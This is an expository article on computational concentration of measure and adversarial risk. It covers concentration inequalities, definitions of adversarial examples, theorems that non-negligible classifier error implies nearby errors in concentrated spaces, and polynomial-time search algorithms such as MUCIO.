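# Computational concentration of measure and adversarial risk under limits on computation

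## Concentration, adversarial risk and bounded computation

Computational concentration of measure is a topic in theoretical computer science that connects probability theory to machine learning. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that is not too small. This matters for classifiers, which are programs that assign a label to an input, such as "cat" to a photograph or "spam" to an email. A small, deliberate change to an input can often make an otherwise accurate classifier err, and researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. If the set of inputs on which a classifier errs is not too small, almost every input in such a space has an adversarial example nearby. An attacker still has to find it, and real attackers have limited computing time. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*,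 asked whether that limit could protect classifiers that would otherwise be vulnerable.

### From coin flips to distances

In 10,000 flips of a fair coin, the number of heads nearly always falls in a narrow band around 5,000. The standard estimate is the Chernoff bound, given in Zhao's lecture notes *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics*. For n flips, the probability that the number of heads differs from its mean by t or more is at most 2e^(−2t²/n). With 10,000 flips, a deviation of 200 or more therefore has probability below 0.07%, and a deviation of 300 or more has probability at most about 3 in 100 million. The width of the band grows in proportion to √n, so with a million flips it is ten times wider as a count but ten times narrower as a share of the total.

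The same fact can be stated geometrically. Each run of 10,000 flips is a point, and the Hamming distance between two points is the number of coordinates in which they differ. Let A be the set of runs with at most 5,000 heads, which make up slightly more than half of all runs. A run with 5,150 heads is at distance 150 from A, because 150 heads must become tails before the run is in A. Similarly, a run has more than 5,200 heads exactly when it is more than 200 changes away from A, which happens with probability at most e^(−8), about 1 in 3,000. Two runs can differ in as many as 10,000 coordinates, so expanding A by 2% of the maximum distance takes it from about half of all runs to more than 99.9% of them.

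This holds for any set that contains half of the runs, not just A. Lawrence Harper proved in 1966 that, among sets of a given size in this space, Hamming balls (all points within some distance of one point) expand the most slowly. A is such a ball, centred on the run of all tails, so any other set with half of the runs expands at least as fast. Zhao deduces that the points within distance t of such a set make up more than 1 − e^(−2t²/n) of the space. Even for a set with only 1% of the runs, nearly all of the space lies within a somewhat larger multiple of √n.

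An equivalent statement concerns functions of the flips that change by at most 1 when one flip changes. If sets expand quickly, any such function stays near its median, because the points where it is at most the median form a set with at least half the probability. The converse follows by applying the statement about functions to the distance to the set. Lugosi (2004), in *Concentration-of-measure inequalities*, remarks that among functions of independent random variables, sums are in a sense the least concentrated. The number of heads is such a sum, so the coin-flip example is close to the worst case.

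### Concentrated spaces

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) considers general metric probability spaces, which are sets of points with a distance between them and a probability distribution over them. The b-expansion of a set S consists of all points within distance b of S. The concentration function α(b) is the largest probability that can lie outside the b-expansion of a set that itself has probability at least 1/2. For n fair coin flips under Hamming distance, α(b) is at most e^(−2b²/n).

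A space has concentration of measure when α(b) falls quickly as b grows. The best-studied case is a normal Lévy family, which is a sequence of spaces, one for each dimension n, whose concentration functions satisfy

α(b) ≤ k₁ · e^(−k₂b²n)

for two constants k₁ and k₂. The n multiplies b² here, while in the coin-flip bound it divides b². The difference is one of units. The definition assumes a normalised distance, under which typical points are about 1 apart. Dividing the Hamming distance by n turns the coin-flip bound into e^(−2b²n), which fits the definition with k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 2. A normalised distance of 1/√n and a change of √n coordinates out of n are the same thing.

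Mahloujifar and colleagues list several normal Lévy families, including the unit cube and, under Euclidean distance, the unit sphere and the Gaussian distribution. The most important family for computational results is product distributions under Hamming distance. A product distribution is a distribution over vectors whose n coordinates are drawn independently. The coordinates need not be bits or all follow the same distribution.

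High dimension alone does not produce concentration, which depends largely on independence. Suppose that someone flips one coin and writes the result down 10,000 times. The sequence of all heads has probability 1/2, and the only other possible sequence, all tails, differs from it in all 10,000 places.

### Risk and adversarial risk

In a classification problem, inputs x come from a distribution, each input has a true label c(x), and the classifier outputs a label h(x). The error region is the set of inputs for which h(x) differs from c(x). The classifier's risk is its ordinary error rate, the probability that a random input falls in the error region.

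An attacker with budget b can change the input by a distance of at most b. Mahloujifar and colleagues define adversarial risk as the probability that some point within distance b of a random input lies in the error region. This is the probability of the error region's b-expansion, and when b = 0 it equals the ordinary risk. Adversarial risk therefore depends on how fast the error region expands as b grows, and in a concentrated space even a small error region expands to cover nearly everything.

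This kind of attack, which changes an input at test time, is called an evasion attack. In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead changes the training data to make a bad outcome of learning more likely. The same geometry applies because a training set of m examples is a vector with m coordinates, and the Hamming distance between the original and poisoned training sets is the number of examples the attacker has replaced.

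### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Researchers do not all mean the same thing by a successful attack. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions by what they compare with h(x′), the classifier's output on the changed input x′:

- Error region: h(x′) differs from c(x′), the true label of the changed input.
- Prediction change: h(x′) differs from h(x), the classifier's own output on the original input.
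- Corrupted instance: h(x′) differs from c(x), the true label of the original input.

Two-bit inputs are enough to distinguish them. Suppose the true label is the first bit and the classifier outputs 1 only when both bits are 1, so it errs only on the input 10. The table shows four single-bit changes.

| Change | Error region | Prediction change | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 → 11 | no | yes | yes |
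| 00 → 10 | yes | no | no |
| 10 → 11 | no | yes | no |
| 10 → 00 | no | no | yes |

When 01 becomes 11, the true label and the classifier's output both change from 0 to 1. The classifier is right before and after the change, yet the attack succeeds under two of the three definitions. When 00 becomes 10, the true label changes but the output does not, so the classifier is now wrong, and the attack succeeds only under the error-region definition. If all four inputs are equally likely and the attacker may change one bit, the adversarial risk happens to be 3/4 under every definition, but the only safe input is 01 under the error-region definition and 00 under the other two.

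The two measures also differ in larger cases. Diochnos and colleagues study classifiers that output 1 when every bit in a chosen group is 1. Suppose the true label depends on 10 bits in this way, and the classifier wrongly requires 20 more. Its error rate on uniformly random inputs is about 0.1%. By their formula, altering its prediction takes 15 bit changes on average. Reaching the error region takes about 5, since setting the 10 relevant bits to 1 is enough and about half of them already are. Measuring prediction changes would therefore overstate the classifier's robustness to attacks that cause real errors by a factor of three.

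The error-region and corrupted-instance definitions disagree most sharply about a perfect classifier. Its error region is empty, so its error-region adversarial risk is zero at any budget. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the true label is the parity of some group of bits, meaning whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. Flipping any bit in the group changes the label, so a classifier that is always right has corrupted-instance risk 1 against an attacker who may flip one bit. The paper calls error-region risk "exact in the ball" and corrupted-instance risk "constant in the ball". *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes an extreme case that fits the second name, in which the attacker may change every coordinate. A constant function then minimises the constant-in-the-ball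 risk, while the true labelling minimises the exact-in-the-ball risk.

The corrupted-instance definition is nevertheless the more widely used of these two, according to *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022). A practical reason is that checking whether x′ lies in the error region requires its true label, and *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that such labels usually do not exist for changed inputs. For photographs, the choice often makes little difference. If the change is too small to alter what the picture shows, c(x′) equals c(x), and the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions agree. If the classifier was also right about the original picture, all three definitions agree.

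Most theorems about concentration use the error-region definition because it guarantees that the classifier is wrong on the changed input and makes adversarial risk equal to the probability of the expanded error region. The definition allows the true label to change, and a change of several times √n coordinates in an abstract space may well change it. Some of the "adversarial examples" in these theorems are inputs whose true class has changed and that the classifier gets wrong.

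### What a limit on computation means

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it takes at most some fixed power of the problem's size n in steps, such as n² or n³. Theorists use this as their working definition of feasible computation, and usually contrast it with exhaustive search. For a run of 10,000 flips, the number of other runs that differ in at most 200 flips has more than 400 digits, so no attacker can try them all.

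Random guessing does little better. If a run has 5,200 heads and the target is at most 5,000, changing 200 coordinates at random turns about 104 heads into tails and about 96 tails into heads. That leaves only about 8 fewer heads, when the target requires 200 fewer. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, show that for a typical run, random sampling among nearby points has only an exponentially small probability of hitting a target of this kind, even though a nearby point in the target exists.

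The algorithms in this field rely on oracles, black boxes that answer queries without revealing how they work. A membership oracle reports whether a given point is in the target set S, and a sampling oracle returns fresh random draws from the distribution. When S is an error region, an attacker can build the membership oracle by querying the classifier and the true labelling at the same point and comparing the answers. This doesn't require seeing inside the classifier, but it does require true labels at arbitrary points, which is a demanding assumption. With images, it might mean asking a person to label each query. Black-box access can also reveal a classifier's whole rule. Diochnos and colleagues point out that this takes n queries for classifiers that output 1 when a chosen group of bits are all 1. The attacker starts from the input of all ones and sets one bit at a time to 0, and the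 output drops to 0 exactly for the bits in the group.

A probability is non-negligible if it is at least 1 divided by some fixed power of n, such as 1/n². An algorithm can observe an event of probability 1/n² by drawing about n² samples, but it would practically never observe one of probability 2^(−n). Standard learning algorithms typically have non-negligible error, since their error bounds shrink only as an inverse power of the number of training examples.

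To make computational concentration precise, Etesami and colleagues consider an algorithm that receives a random point x and has a membership oracle for a set S of probability at least ε and a sampling oracle for the distribution. The algorithm must output a point of S close to x with probability at least 1 − δ over its input and its own random choices, in time polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ. Applied to error regions, this suggests a second measure of vulnerability. The computational adversarial risk of a classifier is the highest probability with which a polynomial-time attacker can move a random input into the error region within the budget. It can never exceed the adversarial risk, which describes an unbounded attacker, who has no limit on running time and succeeds whenever an adversarial example exists.

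### Bounded attackers and bounded learners

Limits on an attacker's computation can help the defender. In cryptography, an attacker with unlimited time could break most ciphers by trying every key, so security rests on the belief that no feasible computation finds the right one. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody ask whether classifiers could be protected in the same way. Even if adversarial examples exist near almost every input, a classifier's computational adversarial risk would be low if polynomial-time attackers could not find them.

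The limit on computation can also apply to the learner, the algorithm that produces the classifier from training data, and this hurts the defender. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, pursue the idea that adversarial examples occur because a robust classifier may exist for a task but no efficient algorithm can learn it. An efficient learner is one whose running time and number of training examples are both polynomial. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) seeks efficient algorithms that achieve both low error and small boundary volume, the probability that an input lies within a distance r of a point that the classifier labels differently. Boundary volume is adversarial risk under the prediction-change definition. The question is whether an efficient learner can find a classifier with low adversarial risk on tasks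 where one exists.

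## Why a small error rate implies adversarial examples in concentrated spaces

In a concentrated space, any classifier with a small but non-negligible error rate has an adversarial example near almost every input. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove this without assuming anything about how the classifier works or how it learned. Let ε be its error rate and α the concentration function of the space, and choose two distances b₁ and b₂ such that α(b₁) < ε and α(b₂) ≤ δ. Then:

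- with budget b₁, the adversarial risk is more than 1/2;
- with budget b₁ + b₂, the adversarial risk is at least 1 − δ.

The theorem needs two distances because α only describes how sets with at least half the probability expand, and an error region usually has much less probability than that.

### The proof in two steps

The first step is to show that the b₁-expansion of the error region E covers more than half of the space. Suppose it does not. Then the set F of points outside it has probability at least 1/2. By the definition of α, the b₁-expansion of F has probability at least 1 − α(b₁), which is more than 1 − ε. Since E has probability ε, it must overlap with the expansion of F, so some point x in E lies within b₁ of some point y in F. This is a contradiction, because every point in F is further than b₁ from E.

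The second step starts from the b₁-expansion of E, which is now large enough for α to apply. Expanding it by a further b₂ leaves out at most α(b₂) ≤ δ of the probability. Every point in the resulting set is within b₂ of a point that is within b₁ of E, so it is within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

For n fair coin flips, α(b) is at most e^(−2b²/n). With n = 10,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, each step takes about 152 changes, for a total of about 303.

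The proof uses only the probability of E, so it holds whether the errors are scattered or clustered, and whether the classifier is a neural network or a lookup table. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that E can be any undesired event that depends on the input, the classifier and the true labelling, not just an error region.

### An explicit distance for product distributions

The coin-flip bound rests on Harper's theorem, which concerns uniformly random bits. A different argument covers every product distribution, whatever values the coordinates take. It uses McDiarmid's inequality, also called the bounded differences inequality. Let f be a function of n independent coordinates that changes by at most 1 when one coordinate changes, and let m be its mean. Then for every λ ≥ 0,

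Pr[f ≤ m − λ] ≤ e^(−2λ²/n) and Pr[f ≥ m + λ] ≤ e^(−2λ²/n).

Now let f(x) be the Hamming distance from x to the target set S, which has probability ε. Changing one coordinate of x changes this distance by at most 1, so the inequality applies. The distance is 0 exactly when x is in S, which happens with probability ε. Setting λ = m in the lower-tail bound gives

ε = Pr[f ≤ 0] ≤ e^(−2m²/n), and therefore m ≤ √(n/2) · √ln(1/ε).

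The average input is therefore close to S. The upper-tail bound then shows that few inputs are much further away than average. It equals δ when λ = √(n/2) · √ln(1/δ), so a fraction of at least 1 − δ of inputs lie within

√(n/2) · (√ln(1/ε) + √ln(1/δ))

of S. Mahloujifar and colleagues use the lower tail in this way to bound the mean distance, and Zhao uses both tails for uniform bits. With n = 10,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, the mean distance is at most 152 and the full distance is again about 303, or 3% of the coordinates.

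Mahloujifar and colleagues quote a bound from Michel Talagrand under which a distance of √(n · ln(1/(εδ))) is enough. McDiarmid's inequality gives the same distance when ε = δ and a smaller one otherwise.

Reducing the error rate ε increases the distance only slowly, because the distance depends on ε through the square root of a logarithm. The table shows how many changes are enough for 99% of inputs when n = 10,000.

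| Error rate | Sufficient number of changes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 259 |
| 1% | 303 |
| 0.01% | 366 |
| 0.0001% | 414 |

Doubling the bound on the mean distance requires raising ε to the fourth power, so a classifier with 1% error would have to reduce its error rate to one in 100 million. The share of coordinates the attacker must change falls as n grows. With a million coordinates and 1% error, about 3,035 changes are enough, or 0.3% of the input.

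### Gaussian inputs and the exact worst case

An isoperimetric inequality identifies which sets of a given probability expand most slowly, so where one is available, it gives the best possible distance. Gaussian inputs have n independent standard normal coordinates. For these inputs, the sets that expand most slowly under Euclidean distance are half-spaces, the sets of points on one side of a flat boundary. Zhao credits this result to Borell and, independently, to Sudakov and Tsirelson.

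An error region with probability 1% expands at least as fast as the half-space where the first coordinate exceeds 2.326, which also has probability 1%. Expanding that half-space by a distance t lowers its threshold to 2.326 − t. It contains 99% of the probability once the threshold reaches −2.326, so t = 4.65 is enough. In general, a distance of Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) + Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) is enough to expand an error region from probability ε to probability 1 − δ, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable.

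This distance of about 4.65 standard deviations does not depend on n, although the inputs get longer as n grows. A typical Gaussian vector with 10,000 coordinates has length about 100, so a change of this size is less than 5% of its length. If an attacker spread the change evenly, each coordinate would move by less than 0.05 standard deviations.

Fair coin flips behave almost identically. The sets that expand most slowly are Hamming balls, and the number of heads in 10,000 flips is approximately normal with a standard deviation of 50, so 4.65 standard deviations is 233 flips. Diochnos and colleagues calculate the distance directly for several values of n and get about 2.34√n, or 234 flips for n = 10,000. McDiarmid's inequality overstates the distance for fair coins by about 30% because it must hold for every product distribution.

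A simple classifier attains this worst case. Suppose the true label is 1 when a run of 10,000 flips has more than 5,000 heads. The classifier is correct on every run except those with at least 5,117 heads, which it labels 0. These are about 1% of all runs. About 99% of runs have at least 4,884 heads, and a run with exactly 4,884 needs 233 more heads to reach the error region.

The same classifier shows an error in the version of the theorem that Mahloujifar and colleagues state for normal Lévy families. Their proof supports a distance of (√ln(k₁/ε) + √ln(k₁/δ)) / √(k₂n), but the printed statement uses the square root of the sum of the two logarithms, which is smaller. For 10,000 fair flips, the printed formula gives 215 changes, but against this classifier that many changes reach the error region from only about 97.6% of runs.

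### Related results from 2018

Several groups proved similar theorems in the same year. Mahloujifar and colleagues observe that proofs based on isoperimetric inequalities give better constants, but that their own proof covers more spaces because it needs only some bound on the concentration function. For example, it applies to random permutations, which have no product structure.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied classifiers that distinguish points on two concentric spheres in n dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. They proved that if a classifier misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the mean distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest misclassified point is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. Among error sets of the same size, a spherical cap gives the largest mean distance.

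They also trained networks on the task. One network for n = 500, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million test points. A search restricted to the sphere nevertheless found errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. Across 60 trained models with three architectures, the measured distances were close to the theoretical maximum for each model's error rate, so on this task only a lower error rate could have made the models much more robust.

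Two other theorems need no assumption about the error rate, because they do not use the error-region definition. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a smooth function g generates each image from a Gaussian vector with d coordinates. "Smooth" can mean that moving the vector by any distance moves the image by at most L times that distance. If the classifier puts no more than half of the images in any one class, a change of size 2L can alter its prediction on more than 80% of them. After normalisation, a typical image has length at least √(d − 1), so the change is small relative to the image when L is much smaller than √d.

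*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) makes a weaker assumption about the inputs, allowing any distribution with bounded density on the sphere or the cube [0,1]ⁿ. On the cube, let U be the maximum density of a class relative to the uniform distribution, and suppose the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to that class. Then all but a fraction 2U · e^(−k²/n) of the class's images are either already misclassified or can be made so by changing at most k pixels. "Misclassified" here means that the output differs from the class of the original image.

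With 10,000 pixels and U = 1, about 230 changes are enough for 99% of the class. With U = 1,000, it takes about 350. But U can grow exponentially with n, and if it reaches eⁿ, the theorem guarantees nothing. We therefore have to find out empirically how concentrated real images are.

### Whether the true label changes as well

Changes of this size can also alter the true label, because the same geometry applies to the true classes as to the error region. Suppose two true classes are equally likely among runs of 10,000 fair coin flips. By Harper's theorem, 99% of runs lie within about 117 changes of each class, so at least 98% have a run of the opposite class within that distance. This is half the 234 changes that may be needed to reach a 1% error region. If the classes are less balanced, the guaranteed distance to the rarer class is longer, but it is no greater than the guaranteed distance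 to an error as long as the rarer class is at least as probable as the error region.

An appendix by Mahloujifar and colleagues proves the general fact for any classifier that does not give almost every input the same label. The proof does not require the classifier to be a machine, so it also holds for the true labelling. Fawzi and colleagues likewise conclude that if a smooth generator with a high-dimensional Gaussian input produced natural images, small changes would fool human observers too. So if human vision is robust to small changes, no such generator describes natural images.

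This is a serious objection to using the theorems to explain imperceptible attacks on image classifiers. A classifier's failure on a changed photograph would be unsurprising if the permitted change were large enough to turn a cat into a dog.

Under the error-region definition, an adversary who moves an input across the true class boundary succeeds only if the classifier mislabels the new input, so a perfect classifier has zero adversarial risk. The theorem is therefore about the classifier's mistakes and does not just restate that the true classes are close together.

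The coin-flip classifier shows that this reply covers only some inputs. A run with 5,030 heads has true label 1, and the classifier correctly outputs 1. Turning 87 tails into heads leaves the true label unchanged but makes the classifier output 0, which is an adversarial example in the ordinary sense. A run with 4,990 heads has true label 0, and the classifier correctly outputs 0. Turning 127 tails into heads moves this run into the error region, but it also changes the true label to 1. The classifier is now wrong because its output stayed at 0 when the true label changed, and few people would call that a successful attack.

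The reply is stronger for classifiers that err on both classes. The target set can be any undesired event, so let S contain only the errors whose true label is 1. If S has non-negligible probability, almost every input with true label 1 is near an error that also has true label 1. The same holds for label 0. Suppose each kind of error has probability 0.5%. Then, by McDiarmid's inequality, at least 98% of inputs are within 314 changes of an error that shares their true label. For these inputs, an attacker does not need to change the true label to reach an error.

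This does not establish that the changed input resembles the original. It may be a different member of the same class, as one photograph of a cat differs from another. The spheres of Gilmer and colleagues avoid this difficulty because their classes are 0.3 apart, further than the mean distance of 0.18 to an error. The distribution on each sphere is concentrated, but the combined distribution is not, because a gap separates its two halves. More generally, if the true classes are well separated and both have non-negligible probability, the input distribution cannot be concentrated at distances smaller than the gap, so the theorem can apply only within each class.

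The objection therefore limits what the theorem implies without refuting it. In a concentrated space, a classifier with non-negligible error cannot be reliable against an attacker who can change a few times √n coordinates. The theorem does not show that the classifier fails under changes too small for a person to notice. That conclusion would require each class of real inputs to be concentrated at those much smaller distances.

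### Existence without a search method

None of these proofs gives an attacker a way to find the nearby error. The first step of the general proof derives a contradiction from the assumption that most points are far from E, without constructing a path from any of them to E. The argument from McDiarmid's inequality bounds the distribution of the distance to S but does not identify the point of S closest to a given x.

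Gilmer and colleagues searched for errors by following the gradient of the network's loss for up to 1,000 steps. This worked well on their networks, but it is not guaranteed to find the nearest error. Finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general. Shafahi and colleagues list computational hardness among the reasons a classifier might be safe in practice despite their theorems.

The difficulty is easiest to see when the direction of the error region is hidden. Suppose s is a secret run of 10,000 flips, and let S be the set of runs that agree with s in at least 5,117 places. S is a Hamming ball with a probability of about 1%, and 99% of runs are within 233 changes of it. An attacker who knows s can change disagreeing flips until the run is in S. An attacker who has only a membership oracle and starts from a run that agrees with s in 5,000 places will get the answer "no" for every run within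 116 changes of the start. These answers don't reveal which flips to change, so the attacker has to query more distant runs to learn anything useful.

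## The first polynomial-time search for nearby errors

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody gave the first polynomial-time algorithm that finds a nearby error. It works for any product distribution under Hamming distance, and they adapted it from an attack in *A Lower Bound for Adaptively-Secure Collective Coin-Flipping Protocols* (Tauman Kalai, Komargodski and Raz, 2018). The algorithm goes through the coordinates of the input once, in order. At each coordinate, it estimates how the possible values affect the chance of ending in the target set S, and it changes the coordinate only if the effect is large enough. It makes these estimates by querying points far from the input.

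### Earlier search problems

The task resembles approximate nearest-neighbour search, which *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in High Dimensions* (Andoni, Indyk and Razenshteyn, 2018) surveys. In that problem, a program receives a list of points and then answers queries. If some listed point is close to the query, the program must return one that is comparably close. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody point out two differences. First, the set S can be far too large to list, so the algorithm can only query an oracle about it. For example, a set containing 1% of all runs of 10,000 coin flips has more than 10^3008 members. Second, the guarantee is weaker in return, because only the average distance over random inputs has to be small, whereas nearest-neighbour search has to do well on every query.

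*Constructive Proofs of Concentration Bounds* (Impagliazzo and Kabanets, 2010) had already turned a proof of concentration into an algorithm, but its output is a group of variables rather than a nearby error. The paper considers n variables that are each 0 or 1. If every group of k variables is all ones with probability at most p^k, as happens when the variables are independent and each is 1 with probability p, then the number of ones rarely exceeds pn by much. If samples show far too many ones far too often, the algorithm picks random groups of variables and estimates how often each group is all ones, until it finds one for which this happens more often than p^k. For example, if the variables are 10,000 copies of a single fair coin flip, any two of them form such a group, because both are 1 with probability 1/2 instead of 1/4.

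Mahloujifar and Mahmoody assume independent coordinates, for which concentration always holds, and look for a point in the set S near a given input. Their algorithm explains why concentration has failed.

### Partial expectations

Suppose the algorithm has settled the first i coordinates. The partial expectation is the probability of ending in S if those coordinates keep their values and the rest take fresh random ones. Before the algorithm settles anything, the partial expectation is the probability of S, which Mahloujifar and Mahmoody call μ. After the last coordinate, it is 1 if the point is in S and 0 otherwise. To end in S, the algorithm therefore has to raise the partial expectation from μ to 1.

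A random value for the next coordinate leaves the partial expectation unchanged on average, so the best available value never lowers it.

An attacker can estimate a partial expectation by keeping the settled coordinates, filling in the rest at random many times, and querying the membership oracle on each completed point. The estimate is the fraction of queries that return "yes". By the Chernoff bound, a hundred times as many queries make the estimate about ten times as accurate.

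This is enough to uncover a hidden direction. Let s again be a secret run of 10,000 fair flips. Let S be the set of runs that agree with s in at least 5,117 places, which has probability 0.99%. Setting the first flip to agree with s raises the partial expectation to about 1.02%, and setting it to disagree lowers it to about 0.96%. With about 1.8 million random completions for each value, the difference is five times its standard error, so the attacker can learn the first flip of s even though a typical completion differs from the starting run in about 5,000 places.

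### The rule for each coordinate

The algorithm starts from a random input x and uses a fixed threshold λ. At each coordinate, it compares the partial expectation before and after settling that coordinate:

- If some value would raise the partial expectation by at least λ, the algorithm uses the best value, whatever x has there.
- If no value would raise it that much, but the value in x would lower it by λ or more, the algorithm also uses the best value.
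- In all other cases, the algorithm keeps the value in x.

Coordinates with many values need the middle rule, unlike fair coin flips, where one side raises the partial expectation by exactly as much as the other lowers it. Suppose a coordinate has 100 equally likely values, of which 99 raise the partial expectation by 0.001 and one lowers it by 0.099. If λ is 0.002, no value raises it enough to justify a change in advance. But one input in 100 has the bad value, and keeping it could make the search fail. The middle rule replaces the value on those inputs and keeps it on the other 99%.

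### Why the search succeeds

Assume for now that the algorithm knows the partial expectations exactly. The final partial expectation is μ plus the sum of n steps, one for each coordinate. The search fails only if this final value is 0, so the steps must add up to −μ. Steps at changed coordinates are never negative, because setting a coordinate to its best value never lowers the partial expectation. The search can therefore fail only if the steps at unchanged coordinates add up to −μ or less.

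Each of those steps raises or lowers the partial expectation by less than λ, since otherwise the algorithm would have changed the coordinate. If we count each changed coordinate as a step of zero, the average step is at least zero, whatever happened before. This is because a random value leaves the partial expectation unchanged on average, and when no value can raise it by λ, the algorithm rejects only values that would lower it.

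A martingale is a sequence of random quantities in which the expected next value, given everything so far, equals the current one. Azuma's inequality limits how far a martingale with small steps can drift. If no step is larger than λ, the total after n steps is −μ or lower with probability at most e^(−μ²/(2nλ²)). The same bound holds when the steps have a positive average, because that only makes a fall less likely. The search therefore fails with probability at most

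e^(−μ²/(2nλ²)).

Let ρ be the attacker's target probability of reaching S. Setting λ = μ/√(2n · ln(1/(1−ρ))) makes the failure probability at most 1 − ρ.

### How many coordinates change

A smaller λ makes the search more reliable but leads to more changes. Some changes raise the partial expectation by at least λ. Others replace a value that would have lowered it. In that case, the new value may raise the partial expectation by very little, and the gain of λ is only relative to the value it replaced. Etesami and colleagues summarize this proof as if every change raised the partial expectation by at least λ.

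The argument still works on average. If the algorithm kept every value, the expected step at each coordinate would be zero. Because of the changes, the expected step is at least λ times the probability of a change. The partial expectation starts at μ and cannot exceed 1, so the expected steps add up to at most 1 − μ. The expected number of changes is therefore at most

(1 − μ)/λ = ((1 − μ)/μ) · √(2n · ln(1/(1−ρ))).

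With n = 10,000, μ = 1/2 and ρ = 0.99, the threshold λ is about 0.0016 and the algorithm makes at most 303 changes on average. McDiarmid's inequality shows that 99% of inputs have a point of S within 211 changes, so the algorithm's bound is only about 1.4 times the distance known to suffice for those inputs.

The limit of 211 changes holds for 99% of inputs, while 303 is an average over all inputs, so some inputs may need many more. Markov's inequality guarantees only that at most 1% of inputs need more than 100 times the average. The 303 result is therefore weaker when there is a strict limit on the changes to each input.

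### Working with estimates

A real attacker has only estimates of the partial expectations. The proof allows for the case where all the estimation errors have the same sign, so each error has to be well below μ/n to keep their sum below μ.

When a coordinate has too many possible values to try them all, the algorithm draws a random sample and uses the best value in it. The sample can miss a value that is very good but very rare. Such a value is also unlikely to occur in x, so the steps at unchanged coordinates still almost always stay below about λ, as Azuma's inequality requires.

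After allowing for these errors, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can raise the probability of S from μ to ρ with an average budget of

(2/μ) · √(n · ln(2/(1−ρ))).

For n = 10,000, μ = 1/2 and ρ = 0.99, this is 921 changes, about three times the figure for exact partial expectations.

The running time is polynomial, but the stated bound grows as n¹². With the settings in the proof, a single estimate in this example would take about 27 quadrillion random completions, which is too many to run in practice. Those settings are very cautious, however. In the example of the secret run, a few million completions were enough to identify the better value of the first flip. The theorem matters because it shows that limiting attackers to polynomial time cannot by itself protect every classifier with a constant error rate on such inputs.

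### Failure for small target sets

The budget is inversely proportional to μ, so it is useless for small target sets. With n = 10,000, μ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.99, it is about 46,000 changes, more than the input's 10,000 coordinates. Even with exact partial expectations, the bound would be about 30,000. The table compares the budget with the distance given by McDiarmid's inequality for n = 10,000.

| Probability of S | Average budget for reaching S with probability 99% | Distance within which 99% of inputs have a point of S |
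|---|---|---|
| 50% | 921 | 211 |
| 10% | 4,604 | 259 |
| 5% | 9,207 | 274 |
| 1% | 46,036 | 303 |

The budget grows so quickly because the same threshold, λ, limits the downward drift and sets the size of the upward steps. The steps at unchanged coordinates can add up to a downward drift of roughly λ√n, which must be smaller than μ or the search may fail. So λ has to be below about μ/√n. But climbing from μ to 1 in steps of that size takes about √n/μ changes, which is more than n once μ is below 1/√n.

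For ρ = 0.99, the budget is smaller than n only if μ is above about 4.6/√n. For a classifier with 1% error, this requires inputs with more than about 212,000 coordinates. A budget of a tenth of the coordinates would require inputs with about 21 million. Learners whose error shrinks with more training data can easily fall outside the useful range.

A passage after the main theorem in the 2018 text reverses the inequalities in this range, which would make the bound useful for small sets and trivial for large ones. Etesami and colleagues give the correct range. The number of changes is a vanishing share of n if μ shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, and it is close to √n if μ shrinks no faster than one over a power of log n.

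The bound can be far larger than the number of changes the search makes for a particular set. In the secret run example, suppose μ is about 1% and the algorithm knows the partial expectations exactly, so the threshold λ is about 0.000033. The algorithm sets roughly the first 535 flips to agree with s, which takes about 270 changes because about half of them already agree. The partial expectation is then 99.9%. By the same argument that bounds the total number of changes, the remaining flips need at most 29 more on average. The search therefore makes about 300 changes, a hundredth of what the bound allows. But the theorem must hold for every set of the same probability, and its proof cannot rule out sets that require far more changes.

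The weakness comes from using the same λ throughout. When the partial expectation is 0.01, a loss of 0.01 reduces it to zero, but when it is 0.9, the same loss hardly matters. A threshold small enough to protect the search at the start is therefore stricter than necessary later. Etesami and colleagues removed the restriction on μ by measuring each gain or loss relative to the current partial expectation.

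## The optimal search algorithm and its proof

Etesami and colleagues call their 2019 algorithm MUCIO, short for Multiplicative Conditional Influence Optimizer. Like the earlier search, it goes through the coordinates once, but its threshold is multiplicative instead of additive.

Their main theorem proves computational concentration for every product distribution under Hamming distance. If S has probability at least ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ MUCIO moves a random input x into S by changing at most a constant times

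√(n · ln(1/(εδ)))

coordinates. Its running time is polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ. When ε and δ are small, even an unbounded attacker needs a distance of this order if S is a Hamming ball, so no algorithm can improve the bound by more than a constant factor.

### The multiplicative rule

Let p be the partial expectation after the coordinates settled so far, and fix a threshold λ. At the next coordinate, MUCIO applies the first of these rules that fits:

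- If some value would raise the partial expectation to at least e^λ · p, use the best value, whatever x has there.
- If the value in x would lower it to e^(−λ) · p or less, use the best value.
- Otherwise, keep the value in x.

When λ is small, e^λ is close to 1 + λ, so a threshold of 0.03 means a change of about 3% of p. If p is 0.01, MUCIO replaces any value that would lower p by 0.0003. If p is 0.9, it keeps values that lower p by up to about 0.027.

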